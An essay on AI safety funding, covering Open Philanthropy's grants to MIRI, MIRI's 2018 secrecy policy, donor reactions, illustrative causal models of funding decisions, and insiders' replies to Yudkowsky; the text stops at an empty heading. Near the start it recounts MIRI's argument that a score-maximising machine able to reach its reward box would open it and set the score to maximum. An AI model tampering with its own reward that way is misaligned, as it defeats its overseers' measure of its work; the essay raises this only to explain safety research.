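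The lack of support among AI researchers has since become the most controversial part of Dewey's argument. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who now works on agent foundations himself, accuses Dewey of deferring to the research taste of people who did not yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. If so, their low estimates of the risk influenced the decision even though Dewey's own was higher. The accusation fits his argument about attracting newcomers fairly well, since that depended on what ordinary AI researchers liked. It doesn't fit the rest of his argument, because he gave the most weight to the opinions of the four advisors, who he believed understood the importance of alignment.

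A commenter on Dewey's post objected that the advisors themselves leaned toward machine learning. Another replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before moving toward machine learning, and that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better.

Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's research on decision theory was an important advance in philosophy, and he blamed social barriers and poor communication for the fact that few professional philosophers had championed it. He didn't make the same allowance for the agent design work because he had no comparable expert praise for it. A few months later, Open Philanthropy cited that kind of praise when it raised MIRI's funding.

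### Why MIRI thought ordinary methods would fail

In an essay by Soares, MIRI (2015) argued that testing is essential but cannot by itself show that a system smarter than people is safe. Its small example was a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design had none of the capacitors that human engineers rely on, and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio signals. MIRI expected the problem to be much worse with more powerful search methods, so it wanted developers to understand why a system should find only acceptable solutions.

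MIRI also argued that some of the missing knowledge is very basic. Nobody knew how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, even given a computer the size of Jupiter. Researchers did know, in principle, how to maximize a score that comes out of a box, by testing every possible hypothesis about how the box works. But if the machine can access the box, its best plan is probably to open it and set the score to the maximum. To make diamonds instead, the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. A faster computer or a simpler goal would not help, since the example already assumes both.

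MIRI used the history of computer chess to argue that such theory can be useful. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no calculating machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play it perfectly, given unlimited computing power. Another forty-six years passed before a practical program, Deep Blue, beat the world champion. Deep Blue relied on the same basic ideas about searching through possible moves, though it did not use Shannon's perfect method. Probability theory has likewise helped people build many different kinds of AI. MIRI therefore expected its own theories to be useful regardless of how people built advanced AI or how long it took.

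If MIRI was right about this, the advisors' condition about deep learning hardly matters. But the chess example shows only that theory sometimes guides practice, and Dewey was asking whether this particular kind of theory would. When Dewey raised the lack of precedents, Soares pointed to the use of Bayesian reasoning in machine learning. That theory is useful, but it is much less ambitious than a complete description of a safe reasoner.

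Later events have settled only part of the disagreement. Elsewhere in *What just happened?*, Ngo accepts that companies have come much closer to general AI by ordinary means, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. This supports the forecast behind Open Philanthropy's choices. But Ngo still hopes to use agent foundations to align neural networks. An early contributor to agent foundations disagreed in a comment on Ngo's series. The commenter enjoys the research as mathematics and philosophy but sees little connection between it and the AI that companies are developing now.

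The difficulty of alignment is also still disputed. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes newer models as more capable and better aligned, but says alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the effort needed, in person-years, with that of past engineering projects. It rates AI safety as harder than making steam engines safe and probably easier than the Apollo program, with perhaps 10% to 20% of the work done.

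### A donor who was not convinced by any agenda

Some donors gave to MIRI without accepting its argument. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, was not convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, was what AI safety needed, and he wanted the field to try several. Work closer to mainstream AI was growing quickly and was short of people more than money, while MIRI had people and had recently missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this difference favored MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 when deciding where to give money rather than labor. He also expected that short-term safety problems would attract plenty of attention as AI improved, so charitable money could do more for long-term work.

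None of these reasons requires a high risk estimate. A donor can avoid much of the dispute about difficulty by asking which neglected work the next dollar would pay for, but still has to think the work has a reasonable chance of mattering. Dewey argued similarly that a 10% chance of the work being useful, together with its neglect, was enough to make him excited about supporting at least some of it.

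Cotton-Barratt's post also shows why judgments of research merit are almost, but not fully, independent of judgments of the risk. He thought Open Philanthropy had judged MIRI's progress quite unfairly, and wondered whether the funder had concentrated on MIRI's solutions. He thought much of the achievement was in stating the problems precisely, after which the solutions were sometimes easy. A reviewer who thinks a problem is unimportant will probably give little credit for stating it well.

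### Two agendas and two funders

An invented example shows how much a funder's beliefs about how hard alignment is can matter. Two equally skilled teams apply for the same grant. One has a foundations agenda worth 10 units of risk reduction if alignment is very hard but only 1 if it is moderately hard. The other has an empirical agenda of experiments on existing AI systems, worth 8 units if alignment is moderately hard but only 2 if it is very hard, because most of the fixes it finds will then fail on more capable systems.

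If *p* is the probability that alignment is very hard, the expected values are:

- foundations agenda: 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*
- empirical agenda: 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 6*p*

The two are equal when 15*p* = 7, so the ranking flips at about 47%.

| Chance that alignment is very hard | Foundations agenda | Empirical agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 47% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 3.2 |

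Two funders could agree on the quality of every proof and experiment and still choose different teams, because one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 80%. Each funder's judgment of the research would then include a view of the risk, even if the funder sincerely told the losing team that it had judged only the research.

The funder at 20% would reject the foundations agenda even if an optimist proposed it, because the decision depends on the funder's beliefs, not the applicant's. The funder is therefore not penalizing applicants for being alarmed. However, people who think alignment is very hard are more likely to propose research that is useful only if they are right. This funder would reject them more often than other applicants, and an outsider who saw only a list of grants could easily mistake that pattern for a penalty on alarm.

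### What a funder's view of the risk cannot explain

Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether someone believes alignment is fairly easy. Open Philanthropy's view of the risk can explain why it found MIRI's agenda irrelevant, but not why the outside academics, who judged only merit, were unimpressed with most of the papers.

Low merit can also change a decision when the funder's estimate of the risk stays the same. Suppose reviewers conclude that the foundations team will achieve only half of what it promises, so that its agenda is worth 5 units instead of 10 if alignment is very hard, and 0.5 instead of 1 if it isn't. The foundations team now ranks first only if the chance of very hard alignment is above about 71%. A funder who puts that chance at 60% would have chosen the foundations team before the reviews, by 6.4 to 4.4, but would now choose the empirical team, by 4.4 to 3.2.

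A high risk estimate doesn't by itself favor foundations research either, because the estimate depends on more than how hard alignment is. One funder might put the risk at 50% because alignment is very hard. Another might give the same figure because companies will rush and skip precautions that would have worked. In the example, the first funder would prefer the foundations agenda and the second the empirical one. If advanced AI arrives soon, there is also less time to prepare and the danger is probably greater, but the 2016 advisors thought that an early arrival through deep learning would make Agent Foundations less useful.

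Extreme pessimism can make both agendas look nearly worthless. Suppose a funder gives a 90% chance that nobody can solve alignment in time, in which case neither agenda is worth anything, 2% to "very hard" and 8% to "moderately hard". The foundations agenda is then worth 0.28 and the empirical one 0.68. The funder would still prefer the empirical team, but might reasonably spend the money on slowing AI down instead. A commentator's essay, *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, attributes this kind of reasoning to MIRI. It describes MIRI as about 99% sure of doom and as trying to stop all research on general AI because any other strategy seems even less likely to work.

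## Does secrecy explain lost grants, and does pessimism explain the secrecy?

A funder can't judge whether research is relevant without knowing what the research is. MIRI made this much harder in November 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, an Axios article, called this a break with computer science's custom of open publishing and reported that no other research organization had yet gone so far.

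This policy, called nondisclosure here, gives donors a reason to give less that is unrelated to how high MIRI thinks the risk is. But if MIRI became secretive because it was alarmed, its alarm may still have indirectly cost it money.

### MIRI's reasons for nondisclosure

Nate Soares (2018) explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which he wrote with help from several colleagues. He listed five reasons briefly, then discussed them at length and added a sixth.

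| Reason | Does it depend on fear of advancing AI capabilities? |
|---|---|
| MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk | No, but it depends on thinking the danger is serious |
| Half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders | No |
| Researchers make faster progress when they don't have to explain and defend their work | No |
| Insights into alignment might help people build more capable AI, and researchers think more freely when they needn't worry about this | Yes |
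| Researchers can check an idea for danger before releasing it widely, rather than before telling their colleagues | Yes |
| By waiting, MIRI can decide later what to release and to whom | Partly |

The fear about capabilities came from the kind of research MIRI does. Soares called its aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Infinity confused even the best mathematicians of 1700, for example, but students today can think about it clearly using concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI hoped to clarify concepts such as optimization in the same way.

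Soares thought success could take two forms. It might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number so that rounding errors stay within known limits. This doesn't make calculations faster, so its discoverer could safely tell everyone about it. Or success might resemble probability theory, which can't by itself recognize a picture of a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning. He thought it was very hard to predict which kind of insight MIRI would produce, and that it might take five or ten years to learn where an idea led.

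Soares also thought the worry itself was slowing the research. He and other MIRI researchers reported flinching away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming further at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. Soares did not check these impressions by comparing what the open and closed sessions produced.

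The other reasons for secrecy could appeal to someone who had no fear of AI. Soares thought MIRI's research was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of discoveries about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the reasons for the research, so he doubted that the papers had helped them much. He also noted that many startup founders find it easier to concentrate when they work in secret, but wrote that MIRI didn't consider this a major reason on its own. Fear of advancing capabilities was probably a large part of the motive, though Soares didn't say how much weight each reason carried.

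Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 10% still has plenty of reason to fear speeding up AI by accident. OpenAI, hardly a pessimistic organization, also predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, according to Axios. Believing that general AI is very close can even weaken the case for secrecy. Soares pointed out that if deep learning was already on the brink of general AI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capabilities. MIRI kept its results private partly because it was unsure that general AI would arrive so soon.

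MIRI had also been alarmed for many years before it adopted the policy. Soares attributed the delay to the policy's drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would have more trouble recruiting, get less feedback from outside researchers, and find it harder to raise money, because prospective donors could not see whether the work was worth supporting. By 2018 these drawbacks mattered less to MIRI, since it had more money and no longer saw outreach as its strength.

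So MIRI's success with donors helped make its secrecy possible. If other organizations behave similarly, the secretive ones will tend to be those that were already well funded, and simply comparing budgets could make secrecy look harmless or even profitable.

### What became of the secret research

Secrecy also deprived donors of one of the few ways to compare MIRI's results with its own expectations. Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations work, had predicted a score for MIRI's 2018 progress in each of five areas, and he later scored the published work. MIRI reported that the published work fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. But more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, and MIRI warned that the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. MIRI made no such predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would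 disclose.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the organization's main private project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The project had looked for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the work moved too slowly. MIRI thought that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that a project moving too slowly was worth giving up even if it might eventually succeed.

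This judgment applied to one project, not to nondisclosure. MIRI was running many other research programs, most of them also private, and some of its staff were still trying to rescue the failed one. Outside critics might have found the problem sooner, or they might have had nothing useful to add. The failure also doesn't prove that donors were right to stay away, since a grant can be a good bet and still fail. But it does show that MIRI's secrecy was weak evidence that it was hiding something valuable.

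### A regular donor stops giving

Nondisclosure changed the mind of one MIRI donor, who writes under the name Larks and publishes an annual review comparing what AI safety organizations produced with what they spent. He had given to MIRI consistently for many years and thought its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace. In December 2018 he wrote that he could not "in good faith" donate again because of its lack of disclosure.

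Besides secrecy, Larks cited MIRI's large budget and reserves. Its budget was bigger than that of any other organization in the review, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019 and already held enough to cover about a year and a half of expenses, while Larks thought one year's reserve was plenty. He might have given his money to a smaller group that year even if MIRI had published everything. But he put the lack of disclosure first, and he raised it again a year later.

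He did not complain about MIRI's pessimism. He had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had donated when it was already alarmed, and called AI safety the most important issue facing mankind. His attitude to MIRI's views had apparently not changed, but MIRI had become less open. This is good evidence that secrecy can lose a donation even when the donor does not object to pessimism.

Larks described a dilemma for donors. If they fund research because someone says "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret", they invite charlatans. An organization might publish nothing because it has achieved nothing, because it enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets, or because it is doing something wrong. But if donors refuse to fund secret work, they reward researchers for revealing ideas that may be dangerous.

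A donor who has nothing against secrecy can still end up refusing good secret research. Suppose half of all projects are worth 10 units and the other half are worthless. When researchers publish, the donor can tell which projects are good and pays only for those. If the research is secret, the donor can't tell them apart and can only expect the average value of 5 units. A donor who can get 7 units elsewhere for the same money will therefore refuse all the secret projects, including the good half. If the donor paid for them anyway, people with worthless projects would have a reason to claim secrecy too, and the average value of secret projects would fall below 5.

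Larks suggested a few ways to deal with the secrecy. Donors could trust people of impeccable morals, but he didn't think the staff at MIRI, or at many other organizations, met that standard. Employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas. His most practical suggestion was that major donors should be insiders who read the secret research and check that it deserves support. Small donors could then rely on the insiders' approval, or the organization could decide that it no longer needed small donors. Larks didn't know whether MIRI was already doing this.

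Insiders would need to be able to judge what they read, and Dewey's trouble with MIRI's agenda in 2016 suggests that we can't assume they could. They would also need to be independent, but the people MIRI would trust with dangerous ideas are likely to be its friends or to share its views. A small donor who can't judge MIRI would therefore have to decide whether to trust the insiders.

Some readers thought Larks gave the change too much weight. One, who had long recommended donating to MIRI, replied to his 2019 review that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's research even when it was open. The few outsiders who engaged with it, such as Christiano, had mostly said they didn't see why it would work. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had checked, and had given more after seeing MIRI's work on logical induction. The first reader agreed, and so wanted MIRI to write up at least a few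 clear results.

The logical induction example supports Larks more than his critics. MIRI reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether the work was safe to publish. If it had decided not to publish, Open Philanthropy might never have received the glowing review that it cited when it raised MIRI's funding in 2017.

A researcher paid by MIRI suggested a compromise in which donors judge an organization by its public output, even if it also does private research. Donors would then treat the private research much like administrative overhead, as spending that brings no visible benefit. A secretive organization could still win support, but its public work would have to justify its whole budget.

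### The funders who kept giving

MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, increased its support despite MIRI's nondisclosure. Its grants rose from $1.4 million in 2018 to an expected $2.31 million in 2019, according to MIRI (2019), and to $4.38 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy evidently did not rule out an organization for being both secretive and alarmed about AI risk.

But the grants might have grown even more if MIRI had kept publishing. MIRI's spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to about $7.4 million in 2020, so a funder covering a constant share of its costs would have paid more each year. Open Philanthropy's share also rose, from about 37% to 59%, so MIRI's growth explains only part of the increase in grants.

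In 2019 Open Philanthropy also shifted the job of setting grant sizes from a single program officer to the committee. If the committee's members liked MIRI better than the program officer had, the change could have hidden a penalty for secrecy. For example, the committee might have wanted to add $3 million and then taken off $1 million because it couldn't see the research. Outsiders would have seen only a $2 million increase.

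The committee's members might have been the insiders Larks had in mind. But Open Philanthropy did not say whether the members read any private results, and it did not mention nondisclosure in explaining its 2019 and 2020 grants. Some of the work it funded was easy to check anyway. MIRI planned to spend part of the 2019 money on a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

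The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were more open about the difficulty. In the fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Helen Toner called MIRI "a challenging organization to evaluate", partly because much of its research was not public. The fund gave MIRI $100,000 anyway. Toner relied on evidence that outsiders could see, including the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires, and a decision theory paper accepted by a leading philosophy journal.

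Oliver Habryka had recommended $50,000 for MIRI a year earlier, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report. He trusted MIRI's leaders enough to expect that they would often be right even when he couldn't see why. He kept the grant small because MIRI already had enough money, not because of nondisclosure. He trusted MIRI partly because Open Philanthropy and other funders he respected had supported it. Their support was roughly the seal of approval that Larks imagined, but it was weaker evidence than it looked because Open Philanthropy itself doubted how well it understood its grantees.

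After the policy, MIRI came to depend more on one large funder. Open Philanthropy provided about 27% of the roughly $5.1 million MIRI raised in 2018. By late December 2020 it had provided about 69% of that year's total, while money from everyone else had fallen from about $3.7 million to $2.0 million. This is consistent with outsiders like Larks withdrawing while better-informed funders stayed. But MIRI also held no formal fundraiser that winter, and its 2018 income had included $1.02 million from one anonymous cryptocurrency investor.

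Two other declines are no easier to interpret. MIRI had 16% fewer donors in 2018 than in 2017, but it announced the policy only in late November, and a boom in cryptocurrency prices had made 2017 exceptional. In 2020 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on catastrophic risks, gave MIRI half of the $600,000 MIRI had expected. MIRI did not explain the shortfall.

MIRI's nondisclosure policy also can't by itself explain why Open Philanthropy apparently made no grants to MIRI after 2020, since the policy was already in force when Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI. By the end of 2020, MIRI had also given up on its main project, and it soon began to shrink. Nondisclosure may still have contributed, because a funder might tolerate two years of private research but lose patience after four.

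### When alarm causes secrecy and when it doesn't

Even if MIRI lost funding because of its secrecy, that wouldn't show whether its pessimism was to blame. Suppose 100 organizations apply to one funder, which backs 20% of secretive applicants and 60% of open ones, regardless of their risk estimates. Of the 40 alarmed applicants, 30 are secretive, compared with only 10 of the 60 moderate ones.

| Applicants | Secretive | Open | All |
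|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 6 grants for 30 applicants (20%) | 6 grants for 10 applicants (60%) | 12 grants for 40 applicants (30%) |
| Moderate | 2 grants for 10 applicants (20%) | 30 grants for 50 applicants (60%) | 32 grants for 60 applicants (53%) |

Among secretive applicants, the alarmed and the moderate do equally well, and the same is true among open ones, although a critic who saw only the last column would suspect a penalty for alarm. The direct effect of alarm, meaning the change in funding due to the risk estimate itself with the applicant's research and conduct held fixed, is zero here.

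Alarm may still matter, depending on why so many of the alarmed applicants are secretive. Perhaps they keep their results private because they are afraid of helping someone build dangerous AI. Secrecy is then a mediator, a factor through which a cause produces its effect:

alarm → secrecy → refusal

In that case, alarm raises the share of secretive applicants from about 17% to 75% (58 percentage points), and secrecy lowers the chance of a grant by 40 points. Multiplying the two (0.58 × 0.40) gives about 23 points, which is the whole gap between 53% and 30%. This is the indirect effect, the change in funding that results from choices the risk estimate led to.

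But perhaps something else makes people both alarmed and secretive. Training in computer security, for instance, might teach them to expect the worst of any system and also to share sensitive information with as few people as possible. The training is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates a misleading link between them:

security training → alarm

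security training → secrecy → refusal

In this case, alarm has no effect on funding, direct or indirect. If one of these applicants became more optimistic about AI, it would stay just as secretive and still have a 20% chance of a grant. The funder behaves the same way in both cases, and every number in the table is the same, so we can't tell them apart from grant records. Alarm could also explain only part of the extra secrecy. If it accounts for half, the indirect effect is about 12 points.

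MIRI's explanation of its policy includes elements of each account. Its worry about speeding up capabilities links alarm directly to secrecy, since there is little reason to hide an idea that would only speed up a harmless technology. Alarm therefore probably had at least some indirect effect on grants. But MIRI was alarmed for years while publishing much of its work, so alarm alone was not enough to make it secretive.

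MIRI's belief that nobody yet understands intelligence well is also a plausible confounder. This belief makes disaster look more likely, because companies can build powerful AI without understanding it, much as evolution produced human minds without any understanding of intelligence. It also makes early results look too confused to be worth sharing. A researcher could hold this belief, expect governments to stop AI in time, and still see little point in publishing half-formed ideas.

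Failed research could be a confounder too. A group whose best idea fails may become more pessimistic about the whole problem, and a funder may turn it down because of the failure. MIRI lost hope in its main project in 2020. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. If a funder refused MIRI between those years, the failure might have both caused the refusal and deepened MIRI's pessimism. But MIRI had doubted most other approaches long before 2020, so the failure cannot explain all of its pessimism.

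### Unusual agendas and thin publication records

An organization's choice of agenda raises the same problem. MIRI wrote in 2020 that it was still pessimistic about most alignment proposals and that its next projects were unlikely to resemble the popular ones. If a funder then rejects those projects as too strange, MIRI's pessimism has cost it money through its choice of agenda.

But people may also choose an agenda because they like it. Soares wrote that most people at MIRI shared a taste for understanding the foundations of things. Many had studied physics, and the programmers tended to be interested in formal logic or probability theory. They might have worked on the mathematics of ideal reasoning even if they had thought AI was safe. If the same taste made them distrust neural networks that nobody can explain, and so raised their risk estimates, it confounds the relationship between those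 estimates and their choice of agenda.

A thin publication record has even more possible causes. Soares was spending little time on papers in 2018, for the same reasons that led MIRI to adopt nondisclosure. This suggests a longer chain with two mediators:

alarm → secrecy → few publications → refusal

He also complained that no AI venue would accept a paper whose main message was that its authors were a little less confused than before. That would keep publication lists short even for optimists who wanted to share everything. A group may also publish little because its research isn't working, and a funder would be right to refuse any group for that reason.

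Publishing more would not always have helped. Open Philanthropy had trouble judging MIRI's research two years before MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy, so secrecy can be blamed for a problem that predates it. Researchers with little public work can also get funded. In the round in which it supported MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $40,000 to one such researcher, mostly because of strong references.

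### Which effect matters for researchers

The obvious way to test whether funders penalize applicants for being alarmed is to compare only applicants who are equally secretive, which statisticians call adjusting for secrecy. In the invented example, the gap between alarmed and moderate applicants then disappears.

Adjusting for secrecy removes a spurious effect if a confounder such as security training produced the gap, but it removes a real effect of alarm if alarm caused the secrecy. In that second case, the result still correctly shows that the funder treats two applicants alike when only their risk estimates differ, but it doesn't show whether researchers lose money when they become alarmed and act on it. The same goes for adjusting for unusual agendas or thin publication records. An analyst who adjusts for everything that alarm might have led an organization to do will find only alarm's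 direct effect on funding, however large the total effect is.

Adjusting for a mediator can even give a wrong answer to the narrower question. Suppose moderate organizations keep secrets mostly when their research is going badly, while alarmed ones do it out of caution. Secretive alarmed applicants will then have better research, on average, than secretive moderate ones, and a funder that can tell good research from bad should fund them more often. If it instead funds 20% of each group, it is penalizing alarm, even though the equal success rates suggest no penalty.

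The direct effect matters most to researchers deciding what number to give when asked about the risk. In the example, a secretive applicant that publicly halved its estimate would still have a 20% chance of a grant, so it would gain nothing by misstating its views.

Researchers also have to decide what to do about their beliefs. If a researcher in the example becomes convinced that a result is dangerous and stops publishing, their chance of a grant falls from 60% to 20%. This is the pressure that worried Larks, and it exists even though the funder ignores applicants' risk estimates. It may lead researchers to publish against their better judgment, or to talk themselves out of the belief that made secrecy seem necessary. The total effect of pessimism on the chance of a grant matters for these decisions, and in this example that effect is entirely indirect, through secrecy. The funder may have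 good reason to prefer applicants whose work it can see, but that preference still makes researchers who withhold results out of caution less likely to get a grant.

The field can also look less alarmed over time even if nobody lies or changes their mind. In the example, alarmed organizations are 40% of applicants but only 27% of grant winners (12 of 44). If the applicants that don't win grants run out of money and close, a later survey of the remaining organizations will show less alarm than there was among all the applicants, and readers may mistake the drop for a shift in expert opinion.

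## Did funders' own risk estimates steer their money?

A funder who thinks alignment is only moderately hard may turn down research that would matter only if alignment were very hard, whoever proposes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky believes something like this happened at Open Philanthropy. In December 2025 he asked insiders to prove him wrong, and several people who knew the organization well replied, including Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. The exchange is an unusually full public account of how a large funder's beliefs about AI affected its grants, although it consists mostly of recollections.

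### The two reports

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that two reports represented the organization's view. He recalled them saying that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on that kind of worldview, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money. Yudkowsky did not name the staff or date the conversation. The people close to Open Philanthropy who replied to the post neither confirmed nor denied his account.

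A report by Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She compared the computation needed with several biological benchmarks. Her median figures for 2020 ran from about 10²⁸ operations, based on what a human brain does in a lifetime, to about 10⁴¹, based on all the animal brains in the history of evolution. After allowing for cheaper computers and better algorithms, she put the median date at about 2050, which is the thirty-year estimate Yudkowsky meant. But the range was wide, and she gave about a 15% chance that such AI would arrive before 2036.

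In the other report, Joe Carlsmith put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He split the route to catastrophe into stages and multiplied their probabilities. Yudkowsky called this a blatant "Multiple Stage Fallacy", objecting that a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Six stages with a 60% chance each, for example, multiply to less than 5%.

The dates limit what these reports can explain. Cotra's draft appeared in September 2020 and Carlsmith's report in 2021, after Open Philanthropy had made its last known grant to MIRI. Staff may have held similar views earlier, but if so, Open Philanthropy still made five grants worth about $14.8 million. The reports could better explain why the grants stopped after 2020, although MIRI may not have applied then.

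### What would have changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky wanted evidence from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many people began to take AI more seriously. He asked whether anyone who expected AI in less than thirty years, or put the chance of "utter AI ruin" above 10%, had real decision-making power over substantial amounts of money. He would also accept evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation and publicity behind such views.

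He said in advance that he would not be impressed by internal debate, forum posts by mid-level employees, or dissenters giving talks or still getting invited to parties. Nor would he be impressed by public statements conceding a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2036. He compared such statements to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling passengers on their way to the lifeboats that his analysis gives a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week.

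*Three key issues I've changed my mind about*, an Open Philanthropy post, explains that the organization designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and program officers. An applicant's chances may therefore have depended more on the beliefs of one or two people than on any overall view of the organization. Outsiders can't easily check who held power over which grant.

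### What insiders replied

Rohin Shah, the former CHAI researcher whose question a staff member had declined to answer, accepted Yudkowsky's summary of Open Philanthropy's beliefs. Shah wrote that if he had to ascribe a view to the organization around 2020, it would be a median timeline of about thirty years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin. He said he knew this partly from non-public information. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky overstated the difference but had its direction right.

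Shah disagreed that these beliefs made much difference to grants for technical research. He thought people almost always want to act on the cases where AI comes sooner and is more dangerous, because those cases are easier to influence. He didn't know whether Open Philanthropy would have funded efforts to persuade the public that the risk was high, though he didn't recall many such projects being ready for funding in 2020. His defense therefore applies to the research MIRI did then, but not to its current public warnings.

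Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, went further. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two figures. Many staff thought they had more chance to make a difference in those cases. Many also put the risk above 10% and their median date for AI less than thirty years away. As evidence, Shlegeris pointed to a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that the cause would have had lower priority if he had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years below 10%. The post is good evidence about timelines. Shlegeris admitted that he had offered none about the risk of misalignment, where AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, but he believed the same was true of that risk.

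Karnofsky objected to judging decisions by forecasts. In November 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. By late 2025 he had come to think it was more than 50% likely by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier forecasts might count as bad. But he thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had been enough reason to act urgently. He recalled spending significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a stock but doesn't need a complete forecast of its price.

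Karnofsky also thought Open Philanthropy would often have done worse by following the people with the shortest timelines, many of whom wanted it to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. He resisted some of what they asked for, but by his account the disagreement was about strategy. An applicant who wanted more money for alignment research might have mistaken it for a disagreement about risk.

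Some evidence from the time counts against Shah's claim that the forecast hardly mattered. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Cotra agreed that the difference between 2050 and 2032 was "a big deal" and said it would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. The organization was running projects that might convince it of much shorter timelines. Both accounts could be true if the date affected how much money went to AI rather than to other causes, but had less effect on which AI researchers received it.

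Yudkowsky's charge also covered effective altruists in Oxford, but figures given in reply contradicted it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Toby Ord reported a 2017 exercise in which eight staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of when they expected human-level AI, without seeing the others' curves. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle date, 2034, was only seventeen years away. William MacAskill added that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had timelines of ten to twenty years at the time. These people did not control Open Philanthropy's money, so their timelines are evidence against the charge about Oxford's beliefs but not the one about funding.

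On publicity, Shah mentioned a report by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, which suggested much faster progress than Cotra's. It came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who did much of the engineering for it said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT. It is therefore unlikely that Open Philanthropy waited until such views were respectable, but it still had not publicly endorsed the report by Yudkowsky's cutoff date.

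### How an unlikely scenario can attract most of the money

Shah and Shlegeris's argument depends on multiplying how likely a scenario is by how much good a grant would do in it. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to a severe scenario, in which standard safety methods fail, and 90% to a mild one, and must choose between work that helps only in the severe scenario and work that helps only in the mild one. The funder should choose the severe-scenario work if the grant would do more than nine times as much good there, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. A funder could reasonably believe the difference is that large if others will fix most of the problems in the mild scenario anyway.

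A funder who gives the severe scenario a 20% chance should favor work on it if that work would be more than four times as effective as work on the mild scenario. At 50%, it only needs to be equally effective. So the funder's estimate still matters, especially for grants near the dividing line. If a grant would do five times as much good in the severe scenario as in the mild one, a funder at 20% would spend it on the severe scenario and a funder at 10% would not. Shlegeris may be right that most of the money went to severe scenarios, but some applicants may still have lost grants because a program officer's estimate was too low.

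Funders also have reason to limit spending on scenarios where disaster is nearly certain, because grants achieve little there. If a grant lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points when alignment is hard, but by only a tenth of a point when it is close to impossible, a funder will concentrate on the first case even if it thinks both are equally likely. The money would then go to cases where the risk is well above 10%, as Shlegeris said, but little would go to work designed for a world as hopeless as the one MIRI describes.

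### What staff thought the risk was

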